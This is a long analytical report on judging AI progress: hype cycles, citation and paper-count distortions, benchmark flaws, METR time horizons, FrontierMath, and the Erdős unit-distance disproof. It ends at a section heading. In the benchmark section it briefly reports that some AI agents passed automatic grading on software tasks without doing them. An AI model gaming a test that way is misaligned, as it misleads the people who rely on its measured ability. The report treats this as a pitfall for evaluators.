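In 2023, Gartner placed generative AI at the top of its hype cycle curve. By June 2024 it had "passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations", according to a report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. Several journalists and commentators drew similar conclusions that summer. Goldman's article appeared on 6 August, and Kovanovic (2024), in *The AI hype is ending*, applied Gartner's curve to generative AI on 23 August. The Los Angeles Times' *The air begins to leak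 out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024) appeared on 5 September, after a fall in Nvidia's share price had cost its chief executive almost $10 billion in a day. The column argued that companies had struggled to find useful applications and that chatbots still invented answers.

Yet on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Gartner's judgement could still have been right, because it concerned business value, which most investment in generative AI had yet to deliver. A company can lose money on a system that is improving quickly, so falling expectations or a falling share price were not evidence that progress in AI had slowed.

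The newspaper counts by Vicsek and colleagues end in 2024, so they can't show whether coverage has fallen since. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* describes a shift from excitement about generative AI towards the foundations needed to use it. Gartner (2026) reported in October that customers' concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

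AI agents show how hard it is to place a technology on the hype cycle while events are still unfolding. Gartner reports that 17% of organisations have deployed them. Under the 2003 scheme, that level of adoption puts agents on the slope of enlightenment, after the peak and the trough. But more than 60% of organisations expect to deploy agents within two years, and Gartner expects more than 40% of agent projects to be cancelled by the end of 2027. Those two forecasts sound more like the peak. The figures may all be right, since many companies can adopt a technology successfully while many others start projects that fail, but a single point on the curve can't represent both.

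An office that wants to predict a peak should write down a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that the share of news articles about AI agents will halve within two years. Placing agents "near the peak" is a much weaker claim because it doesn't specify how far coverage will fall or by when.

### What volume and tone can tell an analyst

A sudden increase in coverage is good evidence that journalists have noticed something, and it usually provides a date and a claim to investigate. But the date may be misleading. Using headlines to date the advance behind ChatGPT, for example, would have put it months too late.

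As with papers, the share of all articles that cover AI is a better measure than a raw count. One announcement can produce hundreds of stories, and the publicity may raise citations to the research behind it. If news coverage and citations rise together, an office may be counting the same event twice.

Changes in tone are even easier to misread because tone depends heavily on whom journalists cite. In the sample from Vicsek and colleagues, a quarter of the articles cited only people invested in the product. If that share doubled to half, with the other two groups shrinking in proportion and the tone within each group unchanged, the share of mostly positive articles would rise from 46% to 54%, although neither AI nor anyone's opinion of it had changed. A similar shift would occur if *The Wall Street Journal* published more about AI and the other newspapers published less.

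Gartner's charts are also a poor substitute for tracking research because they describe a market. In August, Gartner (2024) still listed federated machine learning as an emerging technology. It was already an established topic at AI conferences, where Khanbayov and Kurban's rule had flagged it using papers from 2022. A company choosing security software and a government watching for research advances can reasonably label the same technology differently.

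A news article is most useful to an analyst when it reports a specific result, such as a test score or a task that a system completed, and cites someone outside the company who has tried the system. The analyst can then look for the evidence behind the result. More articles based on the same announcement add nothing to that evidence, whatever their tone.

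## How publicity and machine-written papers distort the counts

Papers that get news coverage often get more citations. Journalists may choose papers that researchers would have cited anyway, or the coverage itself may bring in citations. If it does, hype can raise a topic's citation counts. Hype can also raise publication counts, because researchers can now use language models to write papers quickly on fashionable topics.

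### The New York Times strike

A 1978 strike at *The New York Times* helped researchers separate the two explanations. From August to November, the newspaper printed a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies. Its journalists still chose articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to cover, but the public never saw the coverage.

According to a University of California, San Diego press release (UCSD, 1991), the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues first looked at articles from 1979, when the newspaper was on sale again. They compared the articles the newspaper covered with others of the same type in the same issue of the journal. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year after publication, and significantly more in each of the ten years studied. If journalists had merely picked the best papers, the articles they chose during the strike should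 have had a similar advantage. Phillips concluded from the strike articles that this explanation was wrong.

The release's claim of a disproof is too strong. The strike spanned only about a dozen weekly issues, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in quality. Other media also followed the newspaper's choices, so the effect may come from the wider coverage. The 73% figure comes from medicine before the web, and there is no reason to expect the same number in AI.

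### Randomised trials on Twitter

Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, tested the effect of a single tweet. Eleven scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers, each covered one life-science journal. In each of ten rounds, the coordinator drew five recent articles at random from each journal. The scientist covering that journal tweeted one and left the other four as controls, which gave 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls.

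In the five journals with download data, readers downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 770 tweeted articles to detect a 7% difference and at least 330 to detect a 12% difference.

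They also review four earlier trials, which disagree:

| Trial | Promotion | Citations, promoted papers against controls | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, 130 papers | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years (not significant) | The accounts had few followers |
| Cardiology, 694 papers | Twitter | 12% more | Promoted papers were also free to read for a day, and a corrected analysis was not significant |
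| Thoracic surgery | 13 Twitter accounts | Rose by 3.1 against 0.7 after one year | An outside reanalysis found no benefit, which the researchers dispute |
| Headache research, 48 papers | Press releases, graphics, news and social media | 11–19% more after two years | Significant in two databases but not in a third |

Apart from the disputed surgery trial, the estimates are all between 7% and 19%. An effect of that size would seldom change a detection method's result. If a paper's citations would otherwise have risen from 30 to 80 in a year, a 10% boost would bring them to 88 instead. Ordinary promotion by scientists is therefore a minor source of false alarms, at least in these fields.

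### Influential accounts in AI

AI researchers increasingly rely on social media to find papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied papers shared by two accounts that specialise in recommending them, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and conference or journal, on a similar topic and by authors with similar records. The median paper shared by AK had 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched unshared papers. For Komatsuzaki, the figures were 31 and 12.

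The two men shared half of the papers within a day of their appearing online, so they could not have been choosing them by citation count. Peer reviewers also gave the shared and unshared papers similar scores, although scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. But reviewers may not reward everything that attracts citations. A paper that releases a useful model from a famous laboratory, for example, may attract both a tweet and hundreds of citations without impressing reviewers.

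Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for such hidden influences by using review scores as a control. Before the correction, they estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points. Correcting shrank the estimates, but all stayed above zero. The correction works only if the hidden influences affect citations and review scores equally, which is doubtful. Sharing probably raises citations to AI papers, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

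Early citations can also overstate how long interest will last. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares scientific papers that use AI with papers that don't. The AI papers attracted more citations at first, but their yearly citations then fell faster, and the long-term difference disappeared. An office that measured citation acceleration only in the first few years would have missed this decline.

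### Language models and the number of papers

arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an author's output rises after they start using language models. The researchers left out core AI fields and dated each author's adoption from the first abstract their software flagged as machine-assisted. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar non-adopters, and 53–60% more on two other preprint servers.

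Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper can itself create a rise in output. If the software flags 20% of papers at random, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 20% chance of a flag, but an author who posts five has a 67% chance, so "adoption" tends to fall in a busy month. The months before it must contain no flagged papers, so they tend to have fewer papers than usual. Output then appears to rise even if the author's habits never changed. When Renault and colleagues instead flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was about as large as with a language-model detector.

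In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it doesn't explain the whole rise. Authors flagged in 2023 posted 17–25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, though this comparison has no control group. A stricter comparison, which included future adopters among the controls, gave an increase of about 7%. Neither figure establishes causation, and both reflect models now more than two years old.

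Contaldi (2026) avoided detection software altogether and looked for changes in the growth of arXiv submissions by field.

| Papers on arXiv | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | December 2025 to September 2026, compared with that trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 47% | 5% below |
| Language processing (cs.CL) | 44% | 21% below |
| All computer science | 24% | 6% above |
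| Outside computer science | 8% | 17% above |
| Mathematics | 7% | 27% above |

Until late 2025, the extra growth came from computer science, where AI research was expanding. The surge in other fields began soon after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. It was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk, and single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% in a year. For Contaldi's own study, a language model retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

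Counts of AI papers may still have this problem. The number of cs.AI papers fell slightly short of its trend in 2026 but still grew by 43% in a year. If authors in AI began using language models to write more papers in 2023, the trend already includes those papers. AI conferences are also growing quickly. ICLR received 7,243 submissions for 2024 and about 19,500 for 2026. Some of this growth must come from new researchers, but the totals can't show how much.

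### Which measures suffer

Extra papers distort the measures only if they are unevenly spread across topics. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, 100 of them on one fashionable topic, and 80 of those cite the paper that started the topic. After four such years, authors add 1,000 machine-written papers with no new results. The table compares an even spread of these papers across topics with one that puts 200 of them on the fashionable topic.

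| | Before | Even spread | 200 in one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the field | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Papers on the topic | 100 | 110 | 300 |
| Publication share | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Gain from Kleinberg's burst state (s = 2) | | −34 | 58 |
| Citations to the founding paper | 80 | 88 | 240 |
| Growth in those citations, adjusted for the field | | 0% | 173% |

If the papers are spread evenly across topics, none of the adjusted measures changes. If 200 papers are concentrated in one topic, they nearly triple its share, make its name register as a burst, and accelerate citations to its founding paper. The topic would also pass Khanbayov and Kurban's threshold for an explosion, since its count has tripled.

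Machine-written papers on one topic also make real progress on other topics harder to see. Suppose a genuine advance raised another topic's count from 100 papers to 110, none of them machine-written. If machine-written papers elsewhere helped raise the total by 10% as well, that topic's share would stay at 1.0%.

There is some evidence that the uneven case is closer to reality. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how much of the text in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 was modified by language models. The estimates were highest in computer science, and higher in crowded research areas than in less crowded ones. However, many authors use these models only to polish their English, so modified text doesn't prove that a paper is poor or that it wouldn't have been written otherwise.

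A clearer example is mathematics, where the number of papers roughly doubled between September 2025 and September 2026. Contaldi found that papers in differential geometry rose 2.9-fold, but those in numerical analysis only 1.6-fold. Differential geometry's share of mathematics papers therefore grew by about 39% in one year, while Klavans and colleagues' threshold for exceptional growth was only 26% over three years. Submission counts can't show how many of the new papers contain important results. If Contaldi is right about the cause, the surge reflects more capable AI systems, but a detection method would attribute it to geometry.

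### Changes in wording

Language models also change how authors write, which can cause false bursts. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 21 million abstracts and found a turning point in 2024, when vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tests whether such changes date from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Use of "across" in AI papers began to rise faster around then, but the test also detected a smaller acceleration when run with false dates from 2018 to 2021. Language models seem to have sped up a trend already under way. An office that excludes common words from burst detection will need to update its list as models and writing habits change.

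### Invented and purchased citations

Language models sometimes invent references. A study reported by The Next Web found that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fake reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Fake references have little direct effect on citation counts, because they don't add citations to real papers. They are more useful as a sign that nobody checked the text. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit such papers, though research integrity experts told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026) that the ban may be impossible to enforce at scale.

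Purchased citations inflate the counts directly. In 2024, researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi created a Google Scholar profile for a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for it. Small research fronts are the most vulnerable. Clarivate's 2024 front on recognising crop diseases had 150 citations, so another 50 would have raised its count by a third. Those 50 would have had to come from publications that Clarivate indexes, which is harder to arrange than citations from documents that anyone can post online.

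Authors can also inflate both counts without paying anyone. According to 闻乐 (2026), arXiv complains of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. If a team splits a study into five papers and each cites all the earlier ones, that study produces five papers and ten citations.

### Changes in the databases

Some apparent changes come from the databases' rules. *Attention Authors* (October 2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The rule probably keeps out some weak papers, but it also makes AI topics look smaller than they would have under the old rules.

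Cohen (2026), the director of the social science preprint server SocArXiv, reports that it turned away most papers on AI models for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. Anyone counting those papers on the server would have seen a collapse and then a surge, regardless of how many researchers were writing.

Counts also depend on how a category is defined. Submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years, according to arXiv figures cited by Avasthi (2026), but Contaldi's figures imply that they only doubled. Contaldi counted every paper that lists cs.AI, even as a secondary category. arXiv may have counted only papers with cs.AI as their main category. That count would also rise if authors changed how they label their work. Before reporting a surge, an analyst should check whether it appears under both definitions.

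### Defences

An office can count only papers from selective journals and conferences, or give them more weight. Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence that peer review still filters out weak papers, even when their prose is polished. Among papers with no sign of machine assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or conference. Among machine-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

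That evidence predates the recent surge, and reviewing has changed since then. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI systems wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. Filtering by venue also delays detection by months, and it can't stop counts from rising if conferences accept more papers as submissions grow.

Removing self-citations would eliminate all ten citations in the sliced-study example but leave the five papers. Citation rings are harder to filter out, because researchers on a small new topic also cite one another heavily. Winnink and colleagues even treat an early run of citations from the discoverers' own circle as a possible sign of a breakthrough. Instead of deleting such citations, an office could report counts with and without them.

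Requiring several independent groups guards against one prolific laboratory, but less well against a rise in the number of people publishing. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors. Between the two Septembers, papers increased by 108% and distinct authors by 64%, so counting authors instead of papers would have shown a smaller surge, but still a surge.

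For the same reason, arXiv's limit of two submissions a month, in force since 1 October, may not reduce the total much. Only 23.5% of the mathematics papers from September had an author with three or more papers that month, and the limit could not have affected the rest. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more submissions than in all of October 2025.

Code reuse and replication are more demanding tests, because someone outside the original team has to make the method work. The number of stars a project has on GitHub is the easiest measure of interest in code, but stars can be bought, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have identified millions of suspected fakes. It is safer to count later projects that run the code and report their own results. But one person can now use an AI agent to produce many such projects, so the office still has to check who is behind them.

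There is little direct evidence that any of these filters improves forecasts. Klavans and colleagues found that the number of papers in leading journals helped predict growth, but they tested this on a period before authors had language models. Khanbayov and Kurban did not separately test their requirement that a topic appear at several conferences. An office could measure the benefit by recording its flags with and without each filter, then comparing their precision and recall three years later.

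## Checking a surge against measured performance

A surge in papers doesn't show that any system works better, even after an office has filtered out weak papers and purchased citations. Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) looked for evidence of better performance in *Measuring AI Development* by pairing clusters from the Map of Science with benchmark results.

### Pairing clusters with benchmarks

Clark and colleagues studied three topics. Re-identification systems recognise the same person or vehicle in footage from different cameras. Speaker recognition systems identify people by their voices, and image synthesis systems generate realistic pictures. For each topic, the researchers planned to:

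1. Choose 10–20 central "seed" papers.
2. Find the cluster that contains most of them and measure its growth.
3. Read papers in the cluster to find a widely used benchmark, then record how the best results changed.

This worked for re-identification and speaker recognition.

| | Re-identification | Speaker recognition | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed papers in the chosen cluster | 12 of 14 | 15 of 15 | |
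| Yearly growth in papers, 2010–2020 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Yearly growth in citations, 2010–2020 | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| First benchmark result | Score of 34 (September 2018) | 7.80% errors (June 2017) | |
| Last benchmark result | Score of 69.4 (March 2021) | 0.52% errors (September 2021) | |

The re-identification benchmark, MSMT17, uses footage from 15 cameras. A system receives a picture of one person and ranks the other pictures by how likely they are to show the same person. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the correct pictures rank near the top. The speaker benchmark, VoxCeleb, uses recordings of celebrities. Its error rate is measured at the setting where a system accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one.

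The number of papers on each topic grew faster than AI research as a whole, and the systems improved. But citations to these papers grew more slowly than citations to AI papers in general. Clark and colleagues think this is partly because many of the papers were too recent to have been cited much.

The re-identification result is weaker than it looks. The score rose from 34 to 60.8 in the first 11 months, about three-quarters of the total gain, and by only 8.6 points over the next 19 months. The starting score came from the researchers who built the dataset, before other teams had tried to do well on it. The benchmark also doesn't measure what the surge in papers achieved at the time, because papers increased most between 2015 and 2018 and the first score dates from September 2018.

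In speaker recognition, the first four of the six results come from one Oxford group. The largest proportional drop, from 2.87% to 0.56%, coincides with a switch to a team at Ghent University, so some of it may reflect the change of team rather than a year of progress. Errors still fell 15-fold overall, while papers on the topic had grown only slightly faster than AI papers in general. So the growth rate of a topic's papers is a poor guide to how much its systems have improved.

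Two successes can't show how often a surge in papers accompanies better systems. Clark and colleagues did not look for topics where papers surged but performance didn't improve, or where performance improved without a surge. Both fields also benefited from earlier advances in recognising images and speech, which could have produced the extra papers and the better scores independently.

The method failed on image synthesis. The most promising cluster lacked five of the 12 seed papers and mixed image generation with unrelated work, such as research on generative grammar. Other relevant papers were scattered across clusters on subjects such as facial recognition and deepfake detection. Clark and colleagues left the topic out of the rest of their analysis.

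Their study appeared in December 2021. In 2022, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought image generation to millions of people. An office that required a tidy cluster would have had no result for image generation, the topic of the three that was about to change most visibly. It could still have followed benchmark scores, which don't require a cluster. In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported that a diffusion model had beaten the best generative adversarial networks on a standard measure of image quality.

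### How a better score can mislead

A new method can seem better because researchers compared it with a weak alternative. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods, presented at leading conferences, for recommending items such as films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

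Uneven tuning can have the same effect. Most methods have settings that researchers adjust to get the best results. Suppose an old method scores 60 with its default settings and 66 after careful tuning, while a new one scores 67 after the same amount of tuning. Researchers who tune only the new method will report a gain of seven points instead of one.

In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found this problem in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to images of the same thing. Many re-identification systems depend on it. Researchers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier, but some had used a stronger underlying network for the new method or used test results to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned them all equally, the improvements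 were "marginal at best".

These two studies have different implications for an office. If a better underlying network produced the gain, the best system did improve, but not because of the new method. If a well-tuned old method does just as well, the best available performance may not have changed. The rise in re-identification scores could therefore be a real improvement in systems even if few of the field's own ideas contributed to it.

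A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. One check is to compare its scores on questions the developer could and could not have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest section, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of the others, but neither difference was statistically significant.

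Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but reporting only the best of many scores does exaggerate performance. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high.

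Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Omitting these matters most for small tests. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 38% on Tier 4 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Sometimes the test is flawed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them. Such errors usually make models look worse than they are, because a correct answer doesn't match the faulty answer key. Models can also look better than they are if they find a way to pass automatic grading without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a finding that at least 16% of apparent successes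 on one set of long software tasks were illegitimate.

### Detecting a change of pace

Two public measures outlast individual benchmarks, so they can show a long-term trend.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies on a statistical model to join benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same kind of model for a separate mathematics index, where the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly is:

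chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If a = 1 and b = 0, systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed 50%, 73% and 88% of the time, respectively. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results. Systems can then receive comparable scores without taking exactly the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

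METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, most of which involve software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks so that METR can estimate how long each one takes. METR then fits a curve to each agent's success rate to find its "time horizon", the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

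To test whether progress on such a measure has changed pace, an analyst can:

1. List the models that set a record, with their release dates and scores. For time horizons, take the logarithm, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.
2. Fit one straight line to all the points.
3. Fit two lines that meet at a break, and try different dates for the break until the error is smallest.
4. Check whether the two lines are enough of an improvement to justify the extra complexity.
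5. Repeat the test with some models removed, and report the range of results.

The fourth step is necessary because two lines always fit at least as well as one. A common solution is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each additional number that the analyst fits:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted parameters. The version with the lower BIC is preferred. One line has two parameters (a starting level and a slope), while two joined lines have four (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break). With 20 models, the two-line version is preferred only if it reduces RSS by more than 26%. This threshold may still be too low, because trying many dates makes it easier to find a break by chance.

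*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* applies this test to METR's data. It removed a random 20% of the models in each of a few thousand runs, and two lines clearly fitted better than one. Epoch AI instead relies mainly on prediction. It fits each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicts the next six months of results, then moves the date forward and repeats. It also prepares the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress.

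Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress on the capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024. METR's time horizons sped up less, growing 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI's later test found acceleration on three measures. The data on these fitted best with one line for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast, and another for the rest. But several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data don't establish how fast future progress will be.

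The size of the acceleration also depends on the slope of the slower period before the break, which is affected by pre-2023 estimates that Epoch AI warns are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be gradual, whereas their method assumes a single date. If this one was gradual, "April 2024" is an approximate date for a change that took much longer.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the two measures may share a flaw, so a break in both isn't necessarily independent confirmation. For example, if developers trained their models for tasks that computers can grade, and both measures consist largely of such tasks, both could accelerate without an equal improvement on other tasks.

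A single new model is weak evidence of the pace of progress. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Metavert puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 16 months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* similarly notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the models were released 15 months apart.

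An office can also publish a forecast and check it against new models as they are released. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example, using tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning. A trend fitted to data up to April 2026 predicted a time horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, was already close to that level. This suggests that the old trend was too slow, but the evidence comes from one model and a limited set of tasks, few of them long.

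### How saturation hides progress

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer almost everything correctly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, reached this point within about a year.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The GPT-5 Pro figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The models improved greatly, but the table exaggerates the final jump because Epoch AI corrected the problems between the last two results. If a third of the original 48 problems were faulty and no model received credit for them, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be 56% of the 32 sound problems, rather than 38% of all 48.

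The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems and can no longer distinguish a very strong model from an even stronger one. In the formula above, with a = 1 and b = 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 would add about ten correct answers on a test of 43 such problems, while raising it from 4 to 5 would add only half an answer. An analyst who plotted the raw scores would see progress slow almost to a stop, even if ability were still rising at the same rate.

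METR has a similar problem. Estimating a time horizon requires some tasks that are too hard for the model, and the best agents now complete many of the longest ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its tests can still show that a model has passed that level, but not by how much, so they are poorly suited to detecting an acceleration among the newest models.

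An office should therefore introduce a harder test before models score near the maximum on the old one, and run both on the same models for a while. Without this overlap, it can't relate scores on one test to scores on the other, and may mistake low scores on the new test for a decline.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website that many people use to follow AI's progress in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 652 of the site's 1,217 problems remain unsolved.

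In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as "open", called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explains that "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) presented the work as an example of literature search, which is useful but different from solving an open problem.

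On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946, Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

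*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea by treating each point in the plane as a complex number. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to a point moves it exactly one unit, so a set with many such steps between its points has many unit distances. Erdős's grid uses complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers. The model replaced these with an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems that contain more of the required steps, chosen so that the number of steps grows quickly enough compared with the number of points. Mathematicians had known how to build such sequences since the 1960s but had not applied them to this problem.

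The evidence available on each day was very different.

| Question | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the problem unsolved? | "Open" meant that Bloom knew of no solution | Mathematicians had worked on it for decades, and Bloom had listed it among his top ten Erdős problems in April |
| Where was the solution? | In papers that other people had already published | In a new proof that OpenAI released with the announcement |
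| Who had checked the claim? | No outside mathematician endorsed it, and Bloom rejected it | Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, published a simplified proof |

An analyst could have separated the two cases without understanding the mathematics. In October, tracing one of the supposed solutions to its source would have led to an older paper. In May, the proof was public and the mathematicians had endorsed it by name. Their companion paper was not entirely independent, because OpenAI had asked for it, but any specialist could check the proof for mistakes. Mark Sellke of OpenAI had helped publicise the October claim, and according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he was also one of two people who verified the May proof before its release.

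Stronger confirmation came in June. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version assumes two earlier theorems without proving them, and its developers compared the statements of those theorems by hand with the original sources.

The outside mathematicians also helped establish how important the result was. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, since he had expected a proof to require a major new idea. Bloom noted that most people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Melanie Matchett Wood thought a similar group of experts could have found the counterexample if they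 had looked for it, although nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

In its announcement, OpenAI also suggested that the same abilities would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, which a proof in geometry can't show. An office could therefore have accepted the mathematical result the day it was announced and treated the wider claims as a forecast.

The announcement also left out how often the model had failed. OpenAI had tested it on a collection of Erdős problems and published success rates for the unit distance problem, but not a full list of the attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao is also concerned that companies often don't disclose the cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

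Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to address most of these shortcomings. Bloom chose 65 important problems that were still open in August 2026, and the two of them turned these into 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

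A difference of two conjectures could be luck, but when Adamczewski and Bloom reran GPT-6 Astra with different budgets and settings, it resolved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four. Across all the runs, which cost more than $220,000, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures. This is much better evidence of a capability shift than a single announcement, because the conjectures were fixed in advance and the results include the failures. An office can also use the conjectures to measure further progress, since the model that scored 98% on Tier 4 still failed on 63 of them.

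## Advances inside companies that the literature does not show

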